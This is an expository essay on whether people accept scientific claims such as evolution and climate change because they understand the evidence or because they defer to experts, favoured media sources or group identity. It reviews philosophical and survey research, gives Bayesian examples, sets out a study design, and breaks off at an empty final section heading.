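# Do people accept scientific claims because they understand the evidence or because they trust a favoured media source? How to test it

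## Why almost everyone takes scientific claims on trust

People hold firm views on evolution, vaccines and the climate, but very few have examined the evidence on any of them. Researchers in psychology, political science, education and philosophy have tried to find out what these views are based on. They distinguish accepting a claim from understanding the evidence for it, which people often confuse in everyday talk. Accepting a claim means saying it is true, whether or not one understands it. Understanding the evidence means being able to say what observations support the claim, why they support it, and what would count against it.

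Suppose two neighbours disagree about evolution. Ruth says that humans developed from earlier species of animals, and Carl says they did not. When asked how natural selection works, both say that animals needed thicker fur or longer necks, so they grew them over the generations. Both are wrong. Individuals already differ, pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and leave more offspring if those differences happen to suit their surroundings. Useful traits become more common this way, not because animals need them. Ruth is right about human evolution, but she didn't reach that view by knowing more biology than Carl.

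People's acceptance of a scientific claim is only loosely related to how well they understand it. *Teaching genetics prior to teaching evolution improves evolution understanding but not acceptance* (Mead, Hejmadi and Hurst, 2017) reports tests of about 1,600 secondary-school pupils in the UK, most of whom (78%) accepted evolution before their school lessons on it. The correlation between understanding evolution and accepting it, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, was 0.24 before the lessons and 0.27 after. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, had earlier called believing and understanding "wholly uncorrelated", which is too strong for these pupils. The correlation may be weak partly because the evolution quiz carried only about six marks, and a short test makes any correlation look smaller than it is. Scores on a much longer genetics test correlated more strongly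 with acceptance, at 0.42.

### Testimony, dependence and deference

Ruth got her belief by testimony, which means being told something by a person, institution or outlet rather than finding it out oneself. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), philosophers of rival schools mostly agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge, and perhaps the only way to know as much as we think we do. They disagree about how and when it works.

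In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed some of his own beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He had no evidence of his own for any of them. He could imagine collecting it for one belief, but "intellect is too small and life too short" to do so for all of them.

In Hardwig's argument, a palaeontologist has evidence that whales descend from land mammals. Ruth, a layperson, has none, but she has good reasons to think the palaeontologist has done the work needed to know this. Hardwig argues that these are good reasons for her to believe the claim, even if she has not done the research, is not competent to do it, and perhaps never could be. She cannot judge how good the evidence is and may not even follow how it bears on whales. (Hardwig put himself in this position over relativity, after what he called a losing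 struggle with freshman calculus.) If Ruth's belief were still irrational, then so would be a very large share of what anybody believes in a society with specialists, and people would become less rational as their society found out more, a conclusion Hardwig thought absurd.

Ruth could read up on whales and decide for herself, but she could not do the same for vaccines, the ozone layer and her own irregular heartbeat as well. Someone who tried to do this for every subject would end up with beliefs that Hardwig describes as "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Ruth may raise an objection, even a devastating one, but judging whether it is any good takes the palaeontologist's training. Hardwig therefore holds that if Ruth acknowledges someone as an expert on a question, she cannot rationally refuse to accept the expert's view.

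Ruth's predicament is epistemic dependence, which means relying on someone else who has evidence that one lacks or cannot assess. She responds with deference, which means believing a claim because a source says so, without assessing the evidence for it.

Hardwig allows that a layperson may refuse to defer if she has grounds to think that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues or has given in to pressure from the field. Such suspicions matter more when they come from outsiders, because a colleague who suspects bias can check the argument, whereas Ruth can only accept or reject it. Where the best experts disagree, she should suspend judgement if she can. Carl might well say that biologists fall under one of these exceptions, and Hardwig's argument does not by itself show that he is wrong. Choosing between experts is also hard. Asking other experts helps,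 but it adds to the number of people a layperson has to trust.

Experts also take scientific claims on trust. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper whose 99 authors measured short-lived particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then went through the pictures to isolate 47 events. Many of the 99 would not have known how a given number in their paper was produced. But deference has to have a limit, because it is worth something only if somebody has looked at the evidence. Dellsén therefore holds, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, that judging for oneself is the right ideal for experts within their own field.

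In *Epistemic Similarities Between Students' Scientific and Supernatural Beliefs* (2013), Shtulman asked 140 American undergraduates why they believed in electrons, genes, X-rays, fluoride, black holes and evolution. They cited a source or a body of teaching ("I trust my physics teacher Mr. Murray") in 53% of their answers and evidence in 29%. Their confidence in a belief correlated with how many other Americans they thought shared it, but not with whether they could cite evidence. The 53% may be somewhat high, because Shtulman also counted answers such as "I'm a chemistry major" as deference, and a student who names a teacher may know more than she writes down. The 29% is also generous, because a fact counted as evidence if the student thought it supported the belief. The students attended Harvard and Occidental College, and the general public probably cites evidence less often.

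### Whether testimony is itself evidence

Hardwig also claimed, though other philosophers have attacked the idea, that Ruth's reasons are evidence only that the palaeontologist knows what she is talking about, not that whales descend from land mammals. He argued that Ruth's learning of the palaeontologist's evidence does not strengthen the case for the whale claim. He also argued that when each person in a chain believes something because the next person does, the chain supports that belief only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

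Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, calls this the no-evidence thesis and rejects it. If Ruth has good reason to think that the palaeontologist has good reason to believe something, then Ruth has evidence for it. The palaeontologist herself relies on geologists for the dates of her rocks. If testimony is not evidence, she has no evidence for those dates, and Ruth is wrong to think that the palaeontologist has any. Such cases are common because the division of labour in science makes second-hand assertions by experts "both inevitable and frequent", according to *Expert assertion and knowledge* (2024).

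Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, turns the objection into a piece of probability theory. Let *p* be the claim, E the fact that an expert asserts *p*, and K the statement that the expert has strong evidence for *p*. Write Pr(*p* | E) for how probable Ruth should think *p* once she has learned E. In ordinary cases three things hold:

1. Hearing the expert makes it more probable that the expert has strong evidence: Pr(K | E) > Pr(K).
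2. If the expert has strong evidence, the claim is more probable: Pr(*p* | K) > Pr(*p*).
3. Once Ruth knows whether K is true, the bare fact that the expert spoke does not count against the claim: Pr(*p* | E and K) ≥ Pr(*p* | K), and likewise when K is false.

It follows that Pr(*p* | E) > Pr(*p*). The third condition matters because support does not always pass along a chain. Moretti limits the result to natural science and mathematics to exclude cases like an economist whose forecast of a crash helps cause one.

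Suppose Ruth thinks the claim about whales has a 50% chance of being true. She also thinks palaeontologists would assert such a claim nine times in ten if it were true and one time in ten if it were false. When she hears a palaeontologist assert it, she should raise her estimate to 90%, so it seems she has learned something about whales.

Hardwig's point holds only as a distinction between evidence for a claim and evidence about its source. The fossils are evidence about whales no matter who digs them up, while the palaeontologist's word is evidence about whales only through Ruth's beliefs about palaeontologists. Ruth's move to 90% adds nothing to the palaeontologists' case, and if she tells Carl and Carl tells his sister, there are three believers but no more fossils. Moretti considers a similar defence of Hardwig, on which testimony is evidence for an individual but never for the community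 as a whole. He accepts that this makes the thesis true, but complains that it loses most of its interest, since people who call an expert's word evidence (in a law court, say) rarely mean evidence for the community.

The modest version is enough for designing a test. Hardwig said that most of his argument needs only that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's, and his critics do not dispute that. If the palaeontologist turned out to have faked her data, Ruth would lose her reasons, while someone who had studied other fossils herself would keep hers.

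### From researcher to audience

So far Ruth has been listening to a palaeontologist, which hardly anyone does. A research team writes a paper, a journal reviews and publishes it, the university's press office writes a release, a journalist turns the release into a story, and Ruth reads the story or hears about it from someone who has. According to *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), press releases have become the main link between universities and the media, and most people in Western countries get their current science from the news. Schäfer (2016) argues in *Mediated trust in science* that this communication also produces much of the public's trust in science.

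Hardwig's formula can include the extra link: Ruth has good reasons to believe that a third party has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig's third parties are other experts, such as a doctor who recommends a cardiologist. If the third party is a newspaper, Ruth needs palaeontologists to know about whales and the newspaper to report faithfully what they say. Her reasons for believing that palaeontologists know about whales don't show that the newspaper reports their views faithfully.

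Scientific claims can change between the paper and the news story. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 health-related press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. A third of the relevant releases made a stronger claim about cause and effect than the paper did, for instance by turning "wine drinkers have more cancer" into "wine raises the risk of cancer". *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis on later releases. The table gives the share of news stories that went beyond the paper.

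| Kind of overstatement | Releases from 2011: release overstated / did not | Releases from 2014–15: release overstated / did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 81% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| Animal or cell result applied to people | 86% / 10% | 72% / 9% |
| Advice | 58% / 17% | 49% / 60% |

For the first two kinds, journalists mostly passed on overstatements the university had already made. These associations do not prove that the wording of the press release caused the wording of the story. The result for advice failed to replicate, perhaps because the coding was poor. Bratton and colleagues point out that a journalist who warned readers not to eat too much chocolate would have counted as exaggerating. Journalists also do not always exaggerate. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), an analysis of 1.1 million matched pairs of findings, reports that journalists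 tend to tone down findings from a paper's abstract and overstate findings from its limitations section.

A person's trust in experts can therefore differ from their trust in an outlet's account of those experts. Suppose Ruth fully trusts scientists and reads in her usual newspaper that wine causes stress, when the researchers found only a correlation. She thinks she is deferring to science but is deferring to the newspaper. Carl thinks little of scientists, but he gets a new vaccine because the radio host he has listened to for fifteen years says it is safe. The newspaper and the host can be called favoured sources, meaning outlets, commentators or institutions that a person habitually relies on and prefers to their rivals. A favoured source also chooses which scientists its audience hears, so two people with equal respect for expertise can form opposite ideas of what experts think.

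### Four explanations of one belief

There are four candidate explanations of why Ruth accepts evolution, and the same four are open for Carl's rejection of it.

Ruth may understand the evidence that species share ancestors. Her confusion about natural selection does not quite rule this out, because that evidence is separate from the explanation of how species changed, and she might know the fossils well. Carl might be able to describe the evidence and think it falls short.

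Or she defers to experts, believing what biologists say because she thinks they know. In *The Epistemology of Agreement and the Independence Thesis*, Lougheed describes a very similar person, a non-scientist called Sally who believes in evolution because the experts agree. He says many philosophers would credit her with knowledge. Carl may also be deferring to someone he considers an expert, an author with a doctorate.

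The third possibility is that people defer to a favoured source. Ruth believes the claim because her channel presents it as settled, and Carl disbelieves it because his presents it as a fraud. If this explanation is right, each would have held the other's view if they had favoured the other's channel.

The last is identity expression, which means answering a question to show which group one belongs to rather than to report what one knows. Carl's "no" may be his way of standing by his church, and Ruth's "yes" may be her way of showing that she is not that sort of person. The Cultural Cognition Project interprets the evolution question in American science surveys this way, as a better measure of how religious people are than of how much science they know. Unlike the other three, identity expression explains only the answer a person gives, and leaves open what, if anything, they privately think.

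Real people are hard to sort into these categories. In focus groups that Mead and colleagues held, pupils said that they accepted evolution because their parents or teachers had told them it was true. One asked, "if David Attenborough believes in it then why shouldn't everyone else?" Attenborough is a broadcaster, which suggests a favoured source, but the pupil may well have thought of him as an expert. A religious pupil came to accept evolution, though without strongly believing it, after a teacher said that the Pope agreed with some of the theory. The Pope is not an authority on biology, but he could give the pupil permission to accept evolution and remain in the faith.

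Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo (2023), in *Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science*, asked American adults to rate possible reasons for believing something, from scientific evidence to gut feeling, what friends say and what most of one's political party thinks. Evidence and how well a belief makes sense of things rated highest for both science and religion, though other reasons also mattered. This is compatible with Shtulman's finding that students mostly named a source, because the category for scientific evidence also included scientific consensus and having read something in a scientific article, which are both forms of deference. In a further study, people who went against the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines often held their views in much the way that others hold religious ones. Some people who side with the consensus may be following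 their party too.

All four explanations can be true of one person at once. Ruth may know the whale fossil evidence, trust biologists about the genetics, have heard about both on the same television channel, and like what people infer about her from her answer. Any one of these might be enough to sustain her belief, and if so, removing another would not change her answer.

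## What each explanation predicts, and which claims to test it on

Ruth may not know why she accepts evolution, so asking her will not settle which of the four explanations is right. A researcher can learn more by making the arguments for the claim better or worse, attributing the claim to someone else, or teaching her more about the subject, and then seeing whether her belief changes. The researcher can also see what she does when a source she relies on reverses its position. For each explanation, the table gives the results to expect if it alone explained her belief.

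| If belief rests on | The arguments get better or worse | The claim comes from a different source | The person learns more about the subject | The source reverses itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the evidence | Belief rises or falls with them | Little change | Belief moves towards what the evidence supports | Little change, unless the source gives new evidence |
| Deference to experts | Little change | Belief rises if the new source is more expert, whatever its politics | Little change, unless the lesson covers what experts think | Belief follows the experts, but not a news outlet on its own |
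| Deference to a favoured source | Little change | Belief depends on how much the person favours the new source | Little change, unless the favoured source does the teaching | Belief follows the source |
| Identity expression | Little change | The answer changes only if the new source shows that the group has moved | The answer stays, and the person defends it better | The answer changes only if the group goes along |

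Someone who defers to a source has not weighed its argument, so a worse argument should not change whether she accepts the claim. This prediction fails if she takes a bad argument as a sign that the source is careless.

Deference to a favoured source and identity expression are hard to tell apart, because people's favourite outlets usually belong to their own side. They are easier to distinguish when the outlet and the group disagree. Suppose Carl's radio host announces that humans did evolve from earlier animals, while Carl's church continues to deny it. If Carl changes his mind, he was probably deferring to the host. If he doesn't, he may be siding with his church, but he may also be relying on the evidence as he sees it, or on his author with a doctorate. One reaction is therefore not enough, and the researcher has to compare Carl's reactions with a whole row of the table.

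A belief that stays the same is also weaker evidence than one that changes, because Ruth may have other reasons for holding it. Asking her how sure she is, from 0 to 100, will pick up some changes that a yes-or-no question would miss.

### Why a poll cannot tell them apart

An ordinary poll asks people once what they believe, without varying anything that might affect their answers. *Canadians and Americans at Odds on Origin of Humans on Earth* (Research Co., 2026) reports that 57% of Democrats, 47% of independents and 39% of Republicans in a June 2026 online survey said that humans evolved from less advanced life forms. All four explanations fit these numbers. Democrats might know more biology, trust biologists more, watch channels that treat evolution as settled, or want to look different from religious conservatives. Party also doesn't predict an individual's belief well. In the survey's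 detailed tables (Research Co., 2026), a third of Democrats and half of Republicans chose the answer that God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years.

Asking more questions does not solve the problem. In an older survey on genetically modified food, Pew Research Center found that people who thought scientists clearly understood its health effects were more likely to call it safe. They could have been deferring to experts, or they may have already decided that the food was safe and thought better of the scientists for agreeing with them. Even Zaller (2012), who thinks that many people take their political opinions from leaders they trust, accepts in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that the results of one-off polls fit several causal mechanisms.

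The answers themselves are not very reliable either. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most survey answers come from whatever thoughts come to mind most easily, including those the questionnaire has just prompted, rather than from a settled attitude. The wording matters too. In 2024, 37% of Americans chose the creationist option in Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism*. Only 17% chose the nearest option in a 2023–24 Pew survey, according to *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds*, from the National Center for Science Education, which campaigns for the teaching of evolution. Both surveys let people say that God had guided evolution, but Gallup's creationist option mentioned God and 10,000 years, while Pew's said only that humans had existed in their present form since the beginning of time. The surveys may have differed in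 other ways, but a researcher could not safely treat either figure as the share of Americans who are creationists.

### When leaders agree and when they divide

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist Zaller proposed a theory of where such answers come from. In his theory, people first receive a message, and those who follow politics closely receive more of them. They then accept or reject it depending on whether it fits their values and their party. To notice when a message doesn't fit, they need source cues, which are information about who makes or endorses a claim rather than the reasons given for it. Attentive people pick up more of these cues. When a pollster asks a question, people answer from a sample of the messages they have accepted.

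When leaders on all sides agree, attentive people in every camp hear the same message and have no cue to reject it, so their opinions shift in the same direction. When leaders disagree, attentive people accept their own side's message and reject the other's, so their opinions diverge. Inattentive people hear less of either message, so their opinions change less.

The clearest example of agreement is from August 1971, when President Nixon announced wage and price controls on television. His administration had opposed them until then. Commentators across the political spectrum praised the decision. A survey of political activists happened to be under way, and *The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) reports that support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Most Democratic activists already favoured controls. The general public moved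 by about 10 points in the following weeks.

The Republican activists behaved as the table predicts for people who defer to a favoured source that reverses itself. But they may also have been impressed by the commentators, or thought that the president knew something about inflation that they did not. People may also follow a leader more readily on a policy, such as price controls, than on a matter of fact.

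The change in views on the budget deficit is harder to explain by new information. Zaller compares surveys from 2007, when George W. Bush was running a deficit, and 2011, when Barack Obama was. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem in 2007, and less likely in 2011. In both years the gap was widest among the best-informed people. If people had been reasoning from the size of the deficit, the views of Democrats and Republicans should have moved in the same direction.

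Zaller's best evidence that opinion depends on messages comes from the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more favourable to the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it. On his account, the pro-war message was strong enough to reach both groups, but only the highly informed had heard the newer antiwar message from their own side. The highly informed may also have known more about how the war was going.

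Other researchers have found less support for the theory. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested it on the Canadian election of 1988, which the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. About 80 voters a day gave interviews over 47 days. In the most politically aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, against 30% in the least aware third, which supports the theory's first step. But among voters who knew the parties' positions, the most aware were no more likely than the rest to bring their opinion into line with their party and values, which contradicts the second step. Dobrzynska and Blais also complain that the predictions depend on how intense and how familiar the messages are, so a defender can explain away almost any result afterwards. Anyone who uses the theory to design a test should write down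 which claims leaders dispute, and how intensely, before collecting any data.

Applied to science, the theory implies that attentive Democrats and Republicans should both accept undisputed claims more often than inattentive ones. On disputed claims, attention should raise acceptance in one party and lower it in the other. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) allows a rough check if we use education as a proxy for attention. Among Democrats, 90% of those with a postgraduate degree said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, compared with 63% of those with no more than a high school diploma. Among Republicans, the share was about 20% at every level of education.

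The Democratic figures fit the theory, but the Republican ones fit only partly. Acceptance does not fall with education among Republicans, but the share who attribute the warming to natural causes rises from 29% of the least educated to 48% of those with a postgraduate degree. Perhaps educated Republicans hear more from both climate scientists and their own party, and the two influences roughly cancel out.

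Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that the share of Democrats who blamed human pollution for rising temperatures rose from 72% in 2001 to 90% in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 52% to 28%. A better grasp of the evidence could explain the Democrats' rise, though so could the other three explanations. It cannot explain the Republicans' fall, because the evidence became stronger over those years. Some of the change may come from people switching parties rather than changing their minds about the climate. Zaller notes that some well-informed people did this over abortion.

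In 1992 Zaller pictured experts advising the leaders of each party, but he has since concluded that activists and interest groups do more to decide what a party stands for. If he is right, Ruth and Carl cannot assume that a politician they like is passing on what experts think. He also cites research showing that partisans often repeat their leaders' positions but give them little weight when they vote, which suggests that some of these opinions are closer to expressions of identity than to beliefs.

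### One report, three reactions

People whose beliefs diverge after hearing the same report may still be reasoning correctly. Suppose a newspaper reports that a new weedkiller is harmless to bees. Ruth, Carl and Carl's sister each gave this a 50% chance of being true beforehand. What they should think now also depends on how likely the newspaper was to run the report if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false. The first probability divided by the second is called the likelihood ratio.

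| | Chance of the report if the claim is true | Chance of the report if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| Carl's sister | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | about 55% |
| Carl | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33% |

The rule is Bayes' theorem. Write *p* for the claim and R for the report:

Pr(*p* | R) = Pr(R | *p*) × Pr(*p*) / [Pr(R | *p*) × Pr(*p*) + Pr(R | not *p*) × Pr(not *p*)]

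Ruth trusts the newspaper as she trusted the palaeontologist. Carl's sister thinks it prints more or less anything. Carl thinks it depends on advertising from chemical companies and publishes reassuring stories mainly when there is something to hide. Out of 1,000 reassuring claims, half of them true, he would expect it to report 150 of the true ones and 300 of the false ones. Only a third of those 450 reports would then be true.

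All three follow the same rule, and Carl's loss of confidence is not in itself a sign of bias. He may be wrong about the newspaper, but that is a different mistake from reasoning badly about bees. To judge whether his reaction is reasonable, a researcher therefore has to ask him for both numbers before he sees the report. Starting beliefs matter too. If Ruth had begun at 10%, the same report from the newspaper she trusts would have brought her only to 50%.

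The rule can also justify following a source that reverses itself. Suppose Carl's radio host has attacked the weedkiller for years and now says that it is harmless. Carl thinks the host would say this with probability 0.2 if it were true and 0.01 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 20, so Carl should go from 50% to about 95% confidence that the weedkiller is harmless, even if he thinks the host is wrong about plenty of other things. If an outlet would say the same thing whether or not it were true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Carl should not change his mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, makes this point about UFOs in *Undiscriminating Skepticism* (2010). He does not believe in them, but he argues that an inquiry that would dismiss every sighting, whatever had been in the sky, adds nothing to the case against them. His example is Project Blue Book, the US Air Force's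 UFO inquiry, which he recalls once explained away an experimental aircraft as the planet Venus.

### Choosing the claims

A study should include some claims that no party disputes, such as that matter consists of atoms or that antibiotics kill bacteria. All four explanations predict that people will accept these claims, so they cannot distinguish between the explanations, but they provide a baseline. If people explain atoms no better than they explain evolution, the general agreement about atoms cannot be due to better understanding.

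Opposition to evolution and climate change comes mainly from the right in both Canada and the United States, although a small majority of Canadian Conservative voters (53%) accept evolution. A study that used only these two claims would make Democrats look better at judging evidence than they are. A Democrat who believed whatever her channel told her would probably get both claims right, while a Republican who did the same might well get both wrong.

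The study therefore needs claims that people on the left, or on both sides, resist. Nuclear power and genetically modified food are the usual candidates. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) give recent figures for nuclear power. The party figures for modified food come from a 2016 Pew survey, as reported in FERN's *Pew report reveals that many Americans don’t care what science says*. In the table, Gallup's and Pew's 2026 figures count independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

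| Share who agree that | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans evolved from less advanced life forms | 57% | 39% | Research Co., 2026 |
| The Earth is warming mostly because of human activity | 75% | 21% | Pew Research Center, 2026 |
| The US should put more emphasis on nuclear power | 42% | 52% | Gallup, 2026 |
| The government should encourage nuclear power | 38% | 54% | Pew Research Center, 2026 |
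| Genetically modified food is worse for health | 40% | 39% | FERN, 2016 |

Nuclear power is a fairly poor mirror image of climate change. The gap between the parties is 10 to 16 points, against 54 on the cause of warming, and Democratic support has risen by 10 points since 2021. The questions are also about policy, so a Democrat who thinks reactors are safe may still oppose them because they cost too much. A better question would be about a fact, such as whether nuclear power has killed more people than coal per unit of electricity (it has killed far fewer).

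Genetically modified food is a better example of resistance in both camps, and the survey question is already about a fact. Pew Research Center's later survey, *Americans are narrowly divided over health effects of genetically modified foods*, found that 49% of adults considered such food worse for health. But these surveys are old, and the politics of food has changed. The Make America Healthy Again movement, which the Trump administration promotes, has taken up food additives and pesticides, and CIDRAP's *KFF poll shows 41% of US adults back MAHA agenda* reports that two-thirds of the movement's supporters are Republicans. The same poll, by the health research organisation KFF, found voters almost evenly split over which party they trusted on additives and pesticides. People in both camps may still resist modified food, but somebody should survey them again before relying on this example.

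Claims can change groups within a few years. In 2020, 65% of Republicans wanted the country to prioritise renewable energy over fossil fuels, but by 2026 only 28% did. Their factual beliefs shifted too. Pew Research Center found that the share who thought solar power better for the environment than most other sources fell by 14 points in five years. Claims about childhood vaccines may also change groups. Majorities in both parties want schools to require the vaccines, but Harvard (2026) reports that the share of Americans who call them "very safe" fell from 63% to 57% in one year. Researchers should therefore run a short poll on every claim just before the study begins, using the study's wording.

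Even a well-chosen claim tells us little about people whose friends all give the right answer. Yudkowsky points out that anyone in educated company can get "cheap credit for rationality" by laughing at astrology. What he wants to know is whether a person can tell true from false among beliefs that their own circle (he calls it a tribe) does not hold. Such a person would be more likely to mock these beliefs when they are false than when they are true:

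Pr(mockery | false and not tribal) > Pr(mockery | true and not tribal)

A claim therefore tests a person's judgement only if the evidence contradicts respectable opinion in their circle. Yudkowsky's own examples show how hard such claims are to find. He credits the biologist Richard Dawkins for not laughing at the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, but physicists still debate that interpretation, so he is crediting Dawkins for agreeing with him. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, Yudkowsky suggests starting from a few claims with clear answers, and admits that very few qualify.

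Respectable opinion also differs from place to place. Armstrong (2012), in *global warming is a better test of irrationality*, says that accepting human-caused warming is the default at the English university where he works, and no sign of good judgement. He would give credit to someone who accepts it in a place that discourages the belief. By that standard, a Republican over 65 who accepts it deserves credit, since only 8% of that group do. So does a Democrat who thinks genetically modified food is safe to eat when all their friends avoid it.

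One reader replied to Armstrong that the question tests only how likely a person thinks climatologists are to lie or misread their data, which seems right for anyone who has not studied the climate. The Republican may simply trust climatologists more than he trusts his neighbours, in which case he deserves credit for deferring to experts but not for understanding the evidence. He may also disagree with his neighbours about everything. To check for this, each person's list should include some claims that their circle gets right.

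## Measuring whether people understand the evidence

Ruth cannot be relying on evidence she does not know. To test whether she accepts evolution because she understands the evidence, a researcher therefore has to find out what she understands. The usual method is a quiz, and researchers have written many about evolution. Most measure whether people know what the theory says, which is easier to test than whether they know why biologists believe it.

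### How to build a knowledge test

In *No Missing Link*, Weisberg and colleagues (2018) wrote a test for the whole American public, because earlier ones were mostly for students who had just taken a course. They wrote questions on inheritance, variation, natural selection and adaptation, borrowing some from older tests, and tried them out online and in a telephone survey. They then used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how the chance of a right answer to each question rises with a person's overall knowledge. They rewrote or dropped questions for which the chance hardly rose, because those questions did not separate people who knew more from people who knew less.

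The finished test had 17 questions, worded to ask what scientists think so that people who reject evolution could still show what they know. It was marked out of 26 because two questions let people tick several boxes and gave a mark for each box correctly ticked or left blank. Those boxes account for 11 marks, and someone guessing would get about half of them. If the other 15 questions had four options each, a guesser would score about nine marks in total.

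The polling firm YouGov gave the test to 1,100 American adults in July 2016. At the end of the survey, people chose one of four accounts of how animals and plants came to exist.

| Account chosen | Average mark out of 26 |
|---|---|
| God created them in more or less their current form | 11.8 |
| They developed through natural processes that God guided the entire time | 12.3 |
| They developed through natural processes that God set up and then left alone | 14.3 |
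| They developed entirely through natural processes | 15.2 |

With a pass mark of 60%, or 15.6 marks, 68% of people failed. Even those who believed in wholly natural evolution fell just short on average, so Ruth is a fairly typical believer. The groups' marks also overlap a great deal. If the marks roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen creationist would outscore a randomly chosen believer in wholly natural evolution about 27% of the time.

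The half-mark gap between creationists and people who thought that God guided evolution could easily be chance, so the test did not distinguish the two groups, even though only the creationists deny that evolution happened. When Weisberg and colleagues divided the sample in two, they counted only the other two groups as leaning towards evolution. A researcher who counted everybody except the creationists as accepting evolution would probably find a slightly weaker link with knowledge.

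### What one more mark is worth

Weisberg and colleagues express the link as an odds ratio. The odds here are the number of people who choose one answer for each person who chooses creationism. Each extra mark multiplied the odds of choosing "God set up the processes" by 1.16, and the odds of choosing wholly natural evolution by 1.22. These ratios look tiny, but they compound. Over five marks they come to

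1.16⁵ ≈ 2.1 and 1.22⁵ ≈ 2.7.

Suppose that among people with 10 marks, equal numbers choose creationism and wholly natural evolution. Among people with 15 marks, 2.7 people would choose natural evolution for every creationist, which is 73% of the two groups together instead of 50%. (An odds ratio of 2.7 does not make an answer 2.7 times as probable, though people often read it that way.)

Some of this could be due to religion, since religious Americans are more likely to reject evolution and may also learn less about it. Weisberg and colleagues therefore adjusted for religiosity, political ideology, age, sex and education. Knowledge still predicted acceptance among both liberals and conservatives, but adding it to the model raised a rough measure of explained variation only from 38% to 43%. Knowledge also predicted acceptance less strongly among more religious people. Their figures imply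 that five extra marks multiply the odds of leaning towards evolution by about 2.2 for someone of average religiosity, 3.3 for someone one standard deviation less religious, and 1.5 for someone one standard deviation more religious.

Another of their results makes it harder to conclude that people accept evolution because they understand the evidence for it. The same people took a general test of science and reasoning, with questions such as which gas makes up most of the atmosphere and how often a die will land on an even number. Each mark on this test predicted acceptance of evolution about as well as a mark on the evolution test did, even though the answers to such questions are not evidence for evolution. Both tests may partly measure how much schooling a person absorbed, or how willing she is to learn what scientists say.

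### Why some earlier studies found no link

Bishop and Anderson (1990), in *Student conceptions of natural selection and its role in evolution*, tested American college students before and after a biology course for non-majors. Most of the students thought, much as Ruth and Carl do, that species change because they need to. Students' belief in evolution was unrelated to their scores, both before and after the course. Researchers have cited this result ever since as evidence that knowledge and acceptance are separate.

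Shtulman (2006), in *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution*, used cleverer questions. He told 42 students and three biologists about woodpeckers with one-inch beaks whose only food lives an inch and a half under the bark, and asked what beaks the chicks of any two of these woodpeckers would have. The right answer is that a longer beak is no more likely than a shorter one, and 42% of participants gave it with a proper justification. Another 36% said that the chicks would have longer beaks because they needed them. He also asked which explanation of a basketball team's better season was most like Darwin's theory. About half correctly chose the one in which more people had tried out for the same number of places, so the team's members had changed. The others chose explanations in which the players themselves had grown or improved.

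Shtulman then sorted the participants by how they reasoned. Those who understood natural selection rated the statement that species have changed over time 4.6 out of 5 on average, and those who thought that whole species transform themselves rated it 4.4. But 95% of the students agreed with this statement, so there was hardly any disagreement for knowledge to explain. For the statement that natural selection explains adaptation, the averages were 4.5 and 3.6, a large gap in the direction one would expect if knowledge mattered. Shtulman could not distinguish this gap from chance because only 11 people, three of them the biologists, were in the group that understood natural selection. A study of 42 people will miss a true correlation below about 0.3 more often than not, and Mead and colleagues found one of about 0.25 among British pupils.

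Studies that find no link are also rare. Stewart's master's thesis, *Exploring Patterns of Evolution Understanding, Religiosity, and Evolution Acceptance* (2024), reviewed 39 published studies of understanding and acceptance. Of these, 34 found only a positive link, two found one for some groups or some kinds of evolution, and three, including Bishop and Anderson's, found none. This count is a crude measure, since journals may prefer positive results. Reviewers also disagree on how to count studies. Stewart places a 1983 study by Lawson among the three that found no link, while Weisberg and colleagues list it among those that found one.

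Weisberg and colleagues think they found a link between knowledge of evolution and acceptance of it because they surveyed a wider range of people, used a knowledge test suited to that range, and asked a better question about acceptance. It probably helped to ask about animals and plants rather than humans, and to include the answer that God set up natural processes and left them alone, which Gallup does not offer. Among the most religious people who also knew a lot about evolution, 79% chose that answer, compared with 24% of everybody. With only Gallup's answers to choose from, some of them might have picked creationism, and their knowledge would have seemed to make no difference.

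Small samples and unreliable tests seem to me more likely explanations than the range of people studied, which cannot be the whole explanation because most of the 34 positive results also come from students or teachers.

### Students in three countries

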